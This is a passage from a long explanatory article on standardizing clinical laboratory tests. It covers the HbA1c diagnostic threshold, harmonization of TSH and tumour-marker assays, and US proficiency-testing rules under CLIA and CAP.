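The 1997 data can also be read differently. In *Diagnosing Diabetes With Glucose Criteria*, Davidson (2011) points out that the published thresholds were the lowest values in the first tenth with more retinopathy, but the people with eye damage were probably spread throughout that tenth. For HbA1c, the lowest values in the three groups were 6.7%, 6.9% and 6.2%, while the middle values were 7.8%, 7.5% and 7.4%. Davidson used this argument against the glucose thresholds but still supported 6.5% for HbA1c, because later studies had found no true diabetic retinopathy below it. Their finding is good evidence that 6.5% is low enough, but it doesn't rule out a higher threshold.

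Saudek and colleagues had reached the same number by a different method a year before the committee. They took the average HbA1c in NHANES, 5.17%, and added three standard deviations of 0.45 each, which gives 6.52%. Metrika, a company that made HbA1c tests, had sponsored their meeting.

### Adoption, with conditions

The American Diabetes Association's *Standards of Medical Care in Diabetes* (2010) adopted the threshold and introduced the prediabetes range just below it. It required a laboratory method certified by the NGSP and ruled out point-of-care devices as not accurate enough for diagnosis.

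In 2011 WHO accepted 6.5% as the diagnostic cutoff, provided that quality assurance was strict, assays were aligned with the international reference values, and the patient had no medical condition that would distort the result. It rated the evidence as moderate and left each country to decide whether the test suited its circumstances, since many countries could not afford HbA1c testing or had not standardized it well enough. WHO also advised governments to make accurate glucose tests available in primary care before introducing HbA1c for diagnosis. It found too little evidence to interpret results below 6.5%, so it did not endorse the American prediabetes range, and it warned that a result below 6.5% does not exclude diabetes diagnosed by glucose tests.

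### How laboratory error moves people across the threshold

Suppose a person's true HbA1c is 6.3% and the between-laboratory CV is 10%. In the comparison published in 1994, laboratories that shared a method had a CV of that size at low values. The standard deviation is then 0.63 percentage points, so the 6.5% threshold is 0.32 standard deviations above the true value (0.2 ÷ 0.63). If results are normally distributed, 38% of laboratories would report 6.5% or more. With a CV of 2.5%, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points, the threshold is 1.27 standard deviations above the true value, and the share falls to 10%.

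| True HbA1c | Wrong result | Chance with a CV of 10% | Chance with a CV of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 6.5% or more | 20% | Under 0.1% |
| 6.3% | 6.5% or more | 38% | 10% |
| 6.7% | Below 6.5% | 38% | 12% |
| 7.0% | Below 6.5% | 24% | 0.2% |

Better agreement almost eliminates errors for people half a percentage point from the threshold, but many people closer to it are still misclassified. Rounding adds to the false positives. If a laboratory rounds 6.45% up to 6.5%, the chance of a false positive for someone whose true value is 6.3% rises to 41% with the poorer agreement and 17% with the better.

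False positives matter most in screening, because most people are below the threshold. If people's true HbA1c values were normally distributed with the NHANES average and standard deviation, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 people would have a true value of 6.5% or more. A CV of 2.5% would raise the number with a result that high to about 3, and a CV of 10% to about 30.

Bias alone can move a person from the middle of the prediabetes range to the threshold for diabetes. If a person's HbA1c is 43 mmol/mol, which the master equation converts to 6.1%, a laboratory that reads 5 mmol/mol too high will report 48 mmol/mol, or 6.5%. An error of that size is within the IFCC task force's limit at about this level.

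### What standardization contributed

According to *A1C* (Bloomgarden, 2009), David Nathan, a member of the 2009 committee, told a meeting of diabetes specialists that the change since 2003 was "continued and further standardization" of the assay. The American Diabetes Association also said it had waited partly because the assay had not been standardized earlier.

The two refusals support a more limited claim, that neither outcome data nor standardization was enough on its own. In 1997 the committee had eye data for HbA1c as well as for glucose, but it did not trust laboratories to agree. In 2003 most American laboratories used certified methods, and the committee still declined. By 2009 laboratories agreed more closely, and DETECT-2 had combined data on several times as many people as the 1997 committee had studied. Because both had improved, the timing does not show which change persuaded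 the experts.

With a calibration chain, every laboratory can report 6.5% for the same blood, but that agreement is not evidence that 6.5% is harmful. Saudek and colleagues chose 6.5% from the distribution of results, which shows only that the value is unusual. They justified using it for diagnosis by comparing it with the glucose criteria, which the 1997 committee had based on eye disease.

Standardization helped researchers combine outcome data. One of the Japanese studies in WHO's list put the threshold at 5.8%. If its laboratory used Japan's old scale, that would be about 6.2% on the American scale. But different scales cannot explain all of the disagreement, because another Japanese study put it at 7.3%.

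Doctors needed standardized HbA1c results to use a single threshold everywhere. Without standardization, each laboratory could have set its own threshold, but it would have needed its own data on eye disease to justify the number. Experts did not demand perfect agreement, since they had accepted fixed glucose thresholds for decades even though many glucose instruments were biased. But in the early 1990s, HbA1c results differed too much between laboratories for a common threshold.

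### What better agreement cannot fix

HbA1c depends on how long red cells live as well as on glucose. Weykamp notes that a result of 43 mmol/mol can mean a high risk of diabetes in someone whose red cells are short-lived and a low risk in someone whose cells live longer. In a simple model, HbA1c in IFCC units is proportional to the cells' lifespan, so a person with an HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol and cells that live 120 days would have an HbA1c of 43 if the cells lived about 107 days. That difference of 5 mmol/mol is as large as the laboratory bias in the earlier example, and recalibrating the instrument would not remove it.

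Anaemia can raise or lower HbA1c. Haemolytic anaemia makes it too low because red cells break down early. According to Bloomgarden, iron deficiency anaemia can raise HbA1c by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and treatment with iron lowers it again. Davidson replies that in NHANES the average HbA1c of iron-deficient adults was no more than 0.1 percentage points above that of other adults. Both can be right if most iron deficiency in the general population is mild. The small average difference is reassuring for mass screening, but a patient with severe anaemia could still get a misleading result.

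The American Diabetes Association told doctors to use glucose alone to diagnose diabetes in pregnancy and in anaemia caused by iron deficiency or the breakdown of red cells. For patients with an inherited haemoglobin variant but normal red-cell turnover, it recommended an HbA1c assay that the variant does not affect. These rules work only if the doctor knows about the condition. Bloomgarden argued that the extra tests needed to detect such conditions would make an overnight fast for a glucose test seem preferable.

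The association preferred to confirm a diagnosis by repeating the same test, because the two results were more likely to agree. But if a patient's red cells distort one HbA1c result, they will probably distort the next. Saudek and colleagues had therefore wanted a glucose test to confirm any first result from 6.5% to 6.9%. Their rule protects better against such errors, but it is somewhat less convenient and leaves doctors with more conflicting results to resolve.

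Such conflicts are common. The American Diabetes Association acknowledged that, if everyone with undiagnosed diabetes took both tests, HbA1c at the 6.5% threshold would find a third fewer cases than fasting glucose. It expected that enough extra people would take the HbA1c test, because it is more convenient, to make up the difference. The gap is larger when researchers include the two-hour glucose test. In *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of 10,416 American adults with no history of diabetes, HbA1c identified only 26% of those who met either glucose criterion.

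That figure is evidence against HbA1c only if the glucose criteria are right. Davidson traces the two-hour threshold to studies in which only 77 people developed retinopathy, but the International Expert Committee says the experts who set it in 1979 relied on progression to symptomatic diabetes. Davidson also argues that people who meet a glucose criterion but have a normal HbA1c do not have diabetic retinopathy, so many of the people HbA1c misses may gain little from a diagnosis. Following people with conflicting results for many years would test the criteria better than comparing one with the other.

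Average HbA1c also differs between populations with similar glucose levels. In an American diabetes prevention trial, it was 6.18% in Black participants and 5.78% in white participants after researchers adjusted for glucose, age, weight and other factors. Bloomgarden also cites a rise of 0.4 percentage points between ages 40 and 70 that glucose did not explain. If the same threshold is used for everyone, older people and Black people may therefore be diagnosed at lower glucose levels than others.

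Davidson replies that glucose attached to proteins is one cause of complications, so a higher HbA1c may reflect a higher risk even when blood glucose is the same. A common threshold would then be fair, but it would lead to overdiagnosis in some groups if the difference comes only from how long red cells live. Deciding between these explanations requires data on complications at the same HbA1c in each group. Paxton (2018) reports that David Sacks, who had defended the percentage unit, accepted the evidence for a racial difference but said that researchers were still studying whether it mattered clinically.

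## Aligning tests that have no reference procedure, 2010 onward

Chemists could build reference procedures for cholesterol, which they can purify and weigh, and for HbA1c, which they can identify by a short fragment. Many other tests measure a mixture of related molecules that share one name, and nobody can purify the mixture or say exactly which molecules the test should count.

The test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) is one of the most common of these. The pituitary gland releases TSH to make the thyroid produce hormones, chiefly thyroxine. When the thyroid begins to fail, TSH rises sharply, so doctors usually order this test first when they suspect thyroid disease. TSH is a protein with sugar chains that vary from molecule to molecule and from disease to disease. Laboratories measure it with immunoassays, whose antibodies may bind some forms better than others.

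Manufacturers calibrate TSH assays against WHO standards made from human pituitaries collected after death. Van Uytfanghe, Ehrenkranz and colleagues (2023), in *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone and Thyroid Hormones (Triiodothyronine and Thyroxine)*, explain that pituitary TSH differs from TSH in the blood, so different antibodies may respond to it differently. Mass spectrometry could in theory tell the forms apart, but it is not sensitive enough to detect the scarcer ones, and no such method is in clinical use. Laboratories therefore report TSH in milli-international units per litre (mIU/L), a unit based on the WHO standard rather than on a weighed amount of hormone.

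*Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* (Lorde, Elgharably and Kalaria, 2023) describes a comparison in which Roche's median result for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) was 40% higher than Abbott's. Each manufacturer supplies a reference interval, the range that should cover 95% of healthy people, which ought to compensate for such a difference. Here the intervals made the disagreement worse, because Roche's results were higher but its upper limit was lower. *Harmonization of Serum Thyroid-Stimulating Hormone Measurements Paves the Way* (Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues, 2017) lists upper limits of 4.94 mIU/L for an Abbott assay and 4.20 for a Roche one. A patient with a normal result of 4.0 from Abbott could get 5.6 from Roche, well above the limit. In the comparison, at least one system identified 93 cases of subclinical hypothyroidism, a mild form of thyroid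 failure, but the two systems agreed on only 41.

### The roadmap and the consortium

In October 2010 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry brought together 90 people from 12 countries to discuss tests that have no reference procedure. The resulting plan, *Roadmap for Harmonization of Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (Miller, Myers and colleagues, 2011), called for an organisation that would rank tests by need, keep a public record of who was working on each, and develop procedures for aligning those without a reference method. According to CLN, the association's news magazine, the plan's examples included TSH, the pregnancy hormone hCG, the prostate cancer marker PSA and troponin I, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks.

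The International Consortium for Harmonization of Clinical Laboratory Results began work in 2013. It ranks tests by medical impact, which depends on how heavily doctors and guidelines rely on the result, and records the progress of any existing work. The ranking is partly guesswork because few surveys use commutable samples, so the consortium often can't tell how much patients' results disagree.

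A test can urgently need harmonization and still be a poor candidate for it. Harmonization is feasible only if the methods measure the same kinds of molecule, respond little to anything else and are suitably calibrated across their range. It also requires a stable, commutable reference material, which can be a set of patient samples, and manufacturers willing to share the work and the cost.

The consortium keeps a public record to prevent a repeat of what happened with C-peptide, a fragment that the pancreas releases along with insulin. Several groups independently set out to align C-peptide tests, and manufacturers did not know which group's reference to follow.

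The consortium also proposed an international standard for harmonization protocols, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2020 and ISO confirmed in 2026. It applies when a test has no reference measurement procedure and no suitable reference material. Under ISO's *In vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2020), a protocol has to cover:

- what the test measures, and how closely results must agree;
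- which methods can take part;
- the reference materials, how participants measure them, and how the organisers give each material a single value;
- how each manufacturer changes its calibration, and whether patients' results then agree;
- how the organisers will maintain the agreement and bring in new methods later.

The protocol then takes the place of a reference procedure at the top of the calibration chain. Manufacturers of tests like TSH can therefore cite it to meet Europe's traceability rules. They previously had no recognised protocol for doing so.

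### Recalibrating 14 TSH methods

The IFCC set up a working group on thyroid tests in 2005, according to Theodorsson. The group proceeded in stages, so that a failure would show up before manufacturers had invested much. The first comparison, published in 2010, covered 16 immunoassays, as Westgard reports, and used samples from apparently healthy people. The group next had to find out whether the assays would still agree on blood from patients, whose TSH might carry different sugar chains.

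Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues (2014), in *A Progress Report of the IFCC Committee for Standardization*, tested this with 14 assays and 94 samples from people with underactive, normal and overactive thyroids. They had no reference value, so they averaged the results from all the assays for each sample. If an assay's result was an outlier by more than three standard deviations, they replaced it with a value that fitted that assay's usual pattern and recalculated the average, repeating this until the average stopped changing. They replaced 29 of 1,218 results. After the manufacturers recalibrated to these averages, the CV between assays at mid-range concentrations fell from 9.1% to 5.9%.

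The full trial followed in 2017 and tested one assay from each of 14 manufacturers. The organisers collected 101 patient samples with TSH from almost zero to more than 170 mIU/L. They used individual patients' sera, frozen but otherwise unmodified, which largely avoided the problems of processed materials. Every manufacturer measured all the samples on two days.

The organisers set the targets using robust factor analysis. This statistical method assumes that each sample has a hidden true value, which each assay measures on its own scale. It then estimates the hidden values that best fit the results from all the assays. "Robust" means that a few extreme results have little influence on the estimates.

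Each manufacturer then recalibrated its assay. Alongside the patient samples, it had measured its master calibrators, the in-house materials from which it sets the values of the calibrators it sells. For example, if a master calibrator labelled 5.0 mIU/L gives the same signal as patient samples with a target of 4.4, the manufacturer relabels it 4.4, and patients' results near that level fall by 12%.

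Finally, the manufacturers measured samples from another 120 people, at least six months later. The table shows the CV of the assays' average results.

| Samples | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 101-sample panel, results from 0.5 to 5 mIU/L | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 101-sample panel, results from 0.0175 to 74 mIU/L | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| 120 further people | 11.9% | 4.8% |

The last row is the best evidence because its 120 samples were not used to adjust the assays. The manufacturers had fitted their assays to the other 101 samples, so better agreement on those was almost guaranteed. On the 120 samples, the spread fell by more than half, even though 12 of the 14 manufacturers were by then using new batches of reagents. The assays' median results for these samples ranged from 1.20 to 2.09 mIU/L before the adjustment and from 1.58 to 1.87 after it. The narrower range would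 make it much easier for laboratories to share a reference interval.

The check could not show how well recalibration worked for very low or very high results, because the organisers had chosen the 120 people for their lack of thyroid disease. In the original panel, even after recalibration, the assays' median deviations from the target ranged from −21% to +16% below 0.5 mIU/L, where doctors look for an overactive thyroid. The manufacturers also calculated the new results from the old ones rather than making and selling relabelled calibrators.

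Recalibration improved the assays' averages more than their individual results. Thirteen of the 14 assays met the organisers' limit of 7.8% for average bias, but only eight met the limit for total error, which allowed no more than 5% of results to differ from the target by over 23.8%. In the other six, 7% to 15% of results differed by more than that.

### Why laboratories were still waiting in 2026

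Nine years after the trial, manufacturers had still not formally put the recalibration into use, according to Badrick, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues. Europe has few ways to enforce its traceability rules. Doctors have not demanded the change, and manufacturers would have to pay for it. Rules also differ between countries, so a manufacturer faces separate paperwork for each market. The coordinators are volunteers who must collect, process and distribute patient samples under growing administrative demands.

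In 2013 the consortium helped to organise a meeting between the US Food and Drug Administration and manufacturers. The case made there for a shorter review was that recalibration changes the numbers an assay reports but not its precision or what it responds to. But a manufacturer that recalibrates also has to revise its reference interval and warn its customers, while patients who move between laboratories gain little until its competitors recalibrate too. The 2014 study suggested that only three or four of the 14 assays would change significantly, which may help explain why few doctors were pressing for recalibration.

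Results may have moved closer together anyway. *Evaluation of the Current State of Thyroid Hormone Testing in Human Serum* (Ribera, Sugahara and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 TSH assays at CDC and described the outcome as a success for harmonization. The assays' median biases ranged from −11.7% to +16.0% relative to the average of all assays. Their standard deviation, calculated from the published figures, is about 7.8%. That is much closer to the 2017 trial's 9.5% before recalibration than to its 4.2% afterwards, though the comparison is rough because the samples and assays differed. CAP's *2024-B Harmonized Thyroid (ABTH)* (2024) also reports continuing bias between TSH systems.

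CDC's study also tested whether recalibration would change diagnoses. When each assay used its own reference interval, all 17 put 33 of 39 samples in the same category. After a simulated recalibration, with one interval for every assay, they agreed on 32. Agreement improved near the upper limit, where the share of assays reporting a high result for three samples just above 4 mIU/L fell from 29–41% to 6–18%. But the new lower limit of 0.606 mIU/L happened to be close to the values of two other samples, and the assays now disagreed on how to classify them. Closer agreement between assays can't prevent this when a patient's result is very close to a limit.

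*Improving the reliability of thyroid function tests* (Osa-Andrews, 2026) reports that CDC and the American Thyroid Association have been preparing healthcare staff for standardized thyroid results.

### Agreement on the wrong value

An average of many methods is accurate only if their errors cancel out, and CDC's study shows that they may not. The study also covered free thyroxine, the small share of the thyroid's main hormone that is not bound to proteins. Free thyroxine does have a reference measurement procedure, and all 17 immunoassays gave results that were too low, with a median bias of about −20%. If chemists had lacked the reference procedure and used the immunoassays' average instead, they would have unknowingly set the scale about a fifth too low.

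Nobody can make the same check for TSH. A constant error would do limited harm, since doctors' limits for TSH also come from immunoassays, but an error that changed over time would move some patients' results across those limits. Suppose five methods report 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8 for the same blood, and the consensus is their mean, 4.4. If a new method that reports 4.0 replaces the highest one, the consensus falls to 4.24. Every manufacturer that follows the consensus will then lower its results by almost 4%, although the patients have not changed.

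In the 2017 trial, the choice of assays affected the targets. The organisers calculated one set of targets from 11 assays and another from four. The two sets differed by 0.6% on average, but the target for the highest sample was 172 mIU/L with 11 assays and 193 mIU/L with four, because all four happened to give high results for it. The organisers chose the targets from the four assays, whose manufacturers had also measured a second panel of 95 samples in the same run.

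That second panel is the main protection against drift. Its values are on the original scale, so a new manufacturer can calibrate to it without altering the consensus. The organisers plan to prepare each later panel before the previous one runs out and to measure the two together. The NGSP, which aligned HbA1c methods to a single chosen method, similarly depended on keeping that method stable.

The four assays may drift, so the organisers also planned to follow the daily median of patients' results at many laboratories. *The influence of calibration on bias in quality control and patient results* reports that TSH readings for control samples on one analyser rose by about 8% on average when the laboratory recalibrated it. That is as large as the trial's total allowance for bias, although the effect on patients' results may have been larger or smaller.

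### Methods that respond to different molecules

Recalibration changes all of a method's results at a given level by the same amount, so it cannot help when one method reads higher than another for some patients and lower for others. Suppose a substance exists in two forms, P and Q. Method 1 detects all of P but only half of Q, and Method 2 does the reverse.

| | Form P | Form Q | Method 1 | Method 2 |
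|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 40 | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| Second patient | 10 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The two methods agree on average, so there is no bias to correct, but for each patient one result is 50% higher than the other, and which method gives the higher result varies between patients. According to JCTLM's *Reference materials and reference measuring systems* (2022), traceability may be impossible to establish in such cases.

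TSH assays seem to be largely free of this problem. In the 2014 study, each assay's results correlated with the consensus at 0.995 or higher, which Thienpont and colleagues took as a sign that differences in the sugar chains don't affect the antibodies. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because the samples ranged from 0.04 to 80 mIU/L, and over a 2,000-fold range even methods that often disagree by 20% can correlate almost perfectly. Stronger evidence is that most assays showed no obvious pattern of disagreement for particular samples or groups of patients. But the study excluded pregnant women and people with severe illnesses outside the thyroid, for whom thyroid immunoassays can be unreliable.

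Even assays unaffected by the sugar chains on TSH can mislead doctors. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues point out that some patients with pituitary disease produce TSH that barely stimulates the thyroid, and that immunoassays measure it along with the active hormone. All laboratories could therefore report the same normal TSH for a patient with an underactive thyroid.

Tumour markers, which doctors use mainly to follow cancer during and after treatment, are harder to align. According to *Longitudinal evaluation of external quality assessment results*, researchers discovered one of them, CA 19-9, by making an antibody against colon cancer cells. CA 19-9 is therefore any molecule that carries the sugar structure this antibody recognises, and another manufacturer's antibody may recognise a somewhat different set of molecules. *Method Comparison and Clinical Performance of Breast Cancer Tumor Markers*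 reports an average CV above 25% for CA 19-9 in surveys.

Another marker, carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), has had an international reference preparation since 1975, but this shared material has not brought results from different methods into agreement. Wojtalewicz, Vierbaum and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Longitudinal Evaluation of AFP and CEA External Proficiency Testing*, based on surveys between 2018 and 2022, that the methods still needed harmonizing.

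An IFCC working group began to study tumour markers in 2024. Badrick and colleagues report that in a test at one laboratory, recalibration reduced the average difference between assays for CEA, CA 15-3, CA 19-9 and CA 125, but considerable differences remained for individual patients. The group considers better agreement feasible for CEA and CA 15-3, and chemists are developing new reference materials for both. For CA 19-9 and CA 125, a patient who changes laboratories after cancer surgery could see a result rise from 30 to 45, as in the table, only because the new assay uses a different antibody, and fear that the cancer has returned.

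## What made laboratories and manufacturers comply, 1967 to 2026

Manufacturers have not recalibrated their TSH tests partly because neither regulators nor customers have pressed them to. Laboratories and manufacturers have faced more pressure over cholesterol and HbA1c tests, from the law, professional bodies, guidelines and customers.

### From the 1967 Act to CLIA

The US Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967 applied to laboratories that handled samples across state lines but did not cover those in doctors' offices. According to *A Review and Analysis of the Clinical Laboratory*, fewer than 10% of clinical laboratories had to meet federal quality standards. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards estimated that there were 15,000 or more clinical laboratories and noted that some were under little or no control. Even in the laboratories the Act covered, average accuracy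 did not measurably improve during the first two years of compulsory testing.

In February 1987 Walter Bogdanich reported in the Wall Street Journal on deaths and other harm from laboratory errors. The article opened with a 34-year-old mother of two who had died of cancer. It criticised the lack of regulation, especially for Pap smears (which screen for cervical cancer) and for cholesterol screening in shopping malls. *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, which argues for deregulation and comes from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, describes the press coverage of the time as naive and sometimes sensational.

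Congress held hearings the next year. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that witnesses blamed overworked and unqualified staff for errors that could be fatal. Witnesses also raised doubts about cholesterol screening, according to the New Mexico Department of Health. The federal health department's Office of Inspector General had recommended uniform standards for proficiency testing in all laboratories, and Congress included them in the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which became law on 31 October 1988.

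CLIA covers any laboratory that tests human samples for medical purposes. *Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples* reports that 154,721 laboratories had registered by August 1995. The agency that enforces the law, now called the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), phased in proficiency testing for doctors' offices and other newly regulated laboratories in 1993 and 1994. The first complete year of results was therefore 1995, according to CMS.

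### Fifteen samples a year

Laboratories enrol with an approved testing programme, which only a state or a private non-profit organisation may run. Three times a year, the programme sends at least five samples for each regulated test. US federal regulations (eCFR) limit how far a result may be from the target. For total cholesterol the limit is 10%, so if the target is 200 mg/dL, any result from 180 to 220 is acceptable. Tonks's rule allowed the same range in 1963. For HDL cholesterol, the limit was 30% in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) and is now 20% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is greater.

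To pass, a laboratory must get at least 80% of its results, or four out of five, within the limit. A laboratory that does not take part scores zero. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* calls performance "unsuccessful" if a laboratory fails two rounds in a row or two out of three. The table shows how likely this is for cholesterol if results are normally distributed with a CV of 3% and the programme's target is the true value.

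| Laboratory's bias | Chance of passing one round | Chance of failing at least two of a year's three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 7% | 82% | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 91% |

A laboratory with a 5% bias will almost always pass the test, even though that bias exceeds the national goal of 3% and would put about one man in six in the wrong cholesterol category. The test can identify very inaccurate laboratories, but passing it does not show that a laboratory is accurate enough for the guidelines.

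The first consequences of failure are mild. After one failed round, the laboratory must train its staff, correct the problem and keep a record for two years. After a first "unsuccessful" performance, CMS may order training instead of imposing a penalty. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition*, does not allow this substitution if patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory cannot show that it has acted to correct the problem, or it has a poor compliance record.

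For laboratories that do not improve, the U.S. Code's *Certification of laboratories* allows fines of up to $10,000 for each violation or each day of substantial non-compliance. The government can also suspend, limit or revoke the certificate a laboratory needs to accept samples. Anyone may ask to see a laboratory's proficiency testing results.

### Outside help and waived tests

The law is harshest on laboratories that send their test samples to another laboratory. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, warns that such a laboratory may lose its certificate for at least a year, and that its owner and director may be banned from owning or directing any laboratory for two years. A laboratory must not send test samples out even if it normally sends patients' samples elsewhere for confirmation, which is an exception to the rule that laboratories must treat the two alike.

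The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Medicos Para La Familia* (2019) concerns a Tennessee laboratory that, according to CMS, intentionally sent its March 2015 samples to another laboratory. CMS revoked its certificate, cancelled its right to Medicare payments and fined it. Revocation was mandatory in such cases until Congress made it optional in 2012, according to notes to the statute on the legal reference site CustomsMobile.

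The law exempts laboratories with a certificate of waiver from proficiency testing and routine government inspection. These laboratories perform only "waived" tests, which include tests approved for home use and other simple tests with an insignificant risk of a wrong result. In January 2020 only about 36,000 laboratories had to enrol in proficiency testing, according to CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). That is less than a quarter of the number of laboratories registered in 1995.

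A test can qualify for a waiver if its user is very unlikely to make a mistake, but a simple device can still give inaccurate results, as the AccuMeter home test did. Cholesterol screening in shopping malls helped to prompt the law, yet a screening business that uses only waived devices is exempt from the law's proficiency testing. Two commenters asked CMS to extend this testing to waived tests when it last revised the rules. CMS replied that the statute exempts them.

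### How every user of a biased method can pass

The pass rates in the table apply only if the target is the true value. Most programmes grade each laboratory against its peer group, so if the bias comes from the manufacturer's calibrator, all four laboratories in the table will pass almost every round. Customers then have few failed rounds to complain about, and the manufacturer has less reason to correct its calibrator.

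Before programmes could grade by peer group, CMS used to require them to show by experiment that processing had distorted their samples. Programmes typically skipped these experiments because they were expensive and slow. In 2022 CMS dropped the requirement and let programmes keep grading by peer group. But it forbade them to divide laboratories further by reagent batch, because such small groups could hide manufacturing faults. Grouping by method has the same problem, because it hides a fault that affects every batch.

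Banning peer groups while still using processed samples could make accurate methods look biased. GAO warned in 1994 that such samples would "severely hamper" the government's monitoring of laboratories. It is better to use commutable samples with reference targets, as CAP did for HbA1c.

### CAP's shrinking limits for HbA1c

CAP switched from peer-group to accuracy-based grading of HbA1c in 2007. Genzen and Sacks (2024), both members of CAP's clinical chemistry committee, describe how CAP then tightened the limit for acceptable results. The last column of the table shows the chance that a laboratory would get at least four of five samples within the limit using a hypothetical method that reads 7% too high and has a CV of 2%.

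| Year | Limit | Accepted results for a target of 7.0% | Chance of passing with the biased method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ±15% | 5.95% to 8.05% | Over 99% |
| 2008 | ±12% | 6.16% to 7.84% | Over 99% |
| 2009 | ±10% | 6.30% to 7.70% | 96% |
| 2014 | ±6% | 6.58% to 7.42% | 3% |

Most laboratories using such a method would have noticed little difference at first, but by 2014 nearly all would have failed, however carefully they worked. Those laboratories could complain to the manufacturer or buy another system. CAP also sent participants graphs showing how far each method was from the reference target, so they could see which systems would do better. Genzen and Sacks report that manufacturers used the survey results to improve their calibration.

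More than 95% of participants now pass at 6%. It is hard to know how much of this improvement the limits caused, because CAP tightened them as methods got better, and the NGSP was making its own certification rules stricter over much the same period. Still, CAP's grading gave laboratories a reason to care about a manufacturer's bias, which peer-group grading had not.

### The dispute over the 2022 federal rule

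CLIA's original list of regulated tests left out HbA1c, which laboratories did not routinely perform before 1992. In February 2019 CMS proposed to add it with a limit of 10%. The American Diabetes Association, the American Heart Association, the American College of Physicians and other bodies objected that laboratories in CAP's survey were already meeting 6%. Many commenters wanted 6% and several wanted 5%. They feared that a looser legal limit would encourage manufacturers to let accuracy decline.

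CMS answered that proficiency testing exists to find laboratories that perform worse than their peers, and that neither manufacturers nor standardization programmes should treat its limits as goals. HbA1c testing had improved without any federal limit, so CMS saw no reason a loose one would stop further progress. It also worried that too strict a limit could reduce patients' access to testing. However, when manufacturers complained about strict limits for other tests, CMS said its changes should "drive the health care system toward more accurate methods". If strict limits can do that, a loose limit for HbA1c may miss a chance to make HbA1c testing more accurate.

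The main practical obstacle was CLIA's single limit for all programmes, whatever samples they use. In simulations before the 2019 proposal, laboratories that received non-commutable samples did worse than others, especially with limits below 10%. CMS could not tell whether poorer methods or the samples themselves caused the difference. One testing programme suggested a limit of 6% for commutable samples and 10% for the rest. CMS instead asked the programmes to run new simulations at 5%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and adopted 8% for all programmes in July 2022.

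The programme's suggestion suited the problem better, because a 7% error on fresh blood with a reference target is good evidence of a fault, while the same error on a processed sample may not be. But a 6% limit for everyone would have achieved less than its supporters hoped, because a laboratory whose method is 7% too high would still pass under peer-group grading.

The new rules formally took effect on 11 July 2024, according to CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024), but the HbA1c limit has applied to laboratories only since 1 January 2025. For a sample with a target value of 6.5%, the diagnostic threshold, results from 5.98% to 7.02% pass. A laboratory using the biased method in the table would now pass about half of its federal tests in CAP's survey.

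CAP therefore evaluates each laboratory twice, against an 8% limit for the government and a 6% limit for its own purposes. It does not report the stricter result to accreditation agencies, but the laboratories it accredits must review it. According to NGSP, they must also document corrective action for any result outside 6%. Genzen and Sacks hope the limit will eventually fall to 5%, which manufacturers seeking NGSP certification must already meet. American laboratories now face different HbA1c standards depending on who accredits them and which samples they receive.

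### Pressure on manufacturers

Proficiency testing puts pressure on manufacturers through their customers, while certification and market rules apply to them directly.

| Means | Who must comply | What it checks | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIA proficiency testing | US laboratories, except for waived tests | At least 15 samples a year for each test, often against peers | Training, then possible fines or loss of the certificate |
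| CAP's HbA1c survey at 6% | CAP-accredited laboratories in its accuracy-based survey | Whole blood against a reference target | Investigation and corrective action |
| CDC and NGSP certification | Manufacturers that apply | About 40 patient samples against a reference laboratory | No certificate, and fewer customers |
| US market clearance | Manufacturers that sell in the United States | Evidence submitted before sale | No permission to sell |
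| European traceability rules | Manufacturers that sell in the European Union | Documented link to higher-order references where they exist | In principle, no permission to sell |

A manufacturer can legally sell an assay for many uses without an NGSP certificate, but doing so is commercially risky because American Diabetes Association guidelines recommend certified assays. A laboratory that buys an uncertified one has to explain its choice to doctors. The certification fee is small compared with the sales a manufacturer could lose without a certificate. Nearly all surveyed American laboratories used certified methods by the end of 2002, years before CAP began accuracy-based grading or the federal limit applied, so neither can have caused certification to spread.

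US market clearance is a weak guarantee of agreement, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a device, as it did the AccuMeter, for being equivalent to an older one, which may itself be biased. The FDA's rules are much stricter for HbA1c systems intended to diagnose diabetes, and certification is no longer really voluntary for this use. The manufacturer must have its standardization verified before sale and every year afterwards by a certifying organisation that the FDA accepts, and total error must not exceed 6%.

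European law has required traceability since the 1998 directive, which gave manufacturers a legal reason to adopt the IFCC's reference system for HbA1c. Under that directive, manufacturers of most tests could declare their own compliance. A regulation that began to apply in 2022 requires outside bodies to review many more tests, but its last transition period runs to the end of 2029. Even full compliance would not guarantee that patients' results agree, because a documented calibration chain can include a material that is not commutable.

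### Does compulsory testing improve results?

The timing suggests that CLIA contributed little to the main improvements. Most of the fall in the between-laboratory CV for cholesterol came before Congress passed the law, and HbA1c results came into much closer agreement during three decades when no federal limit applied to them. CMS also tends to regulate tests only after they have become reasonably consistent. For example, it left vitamin D off its new list because methods were not standardized well enough to support proficiency testing.

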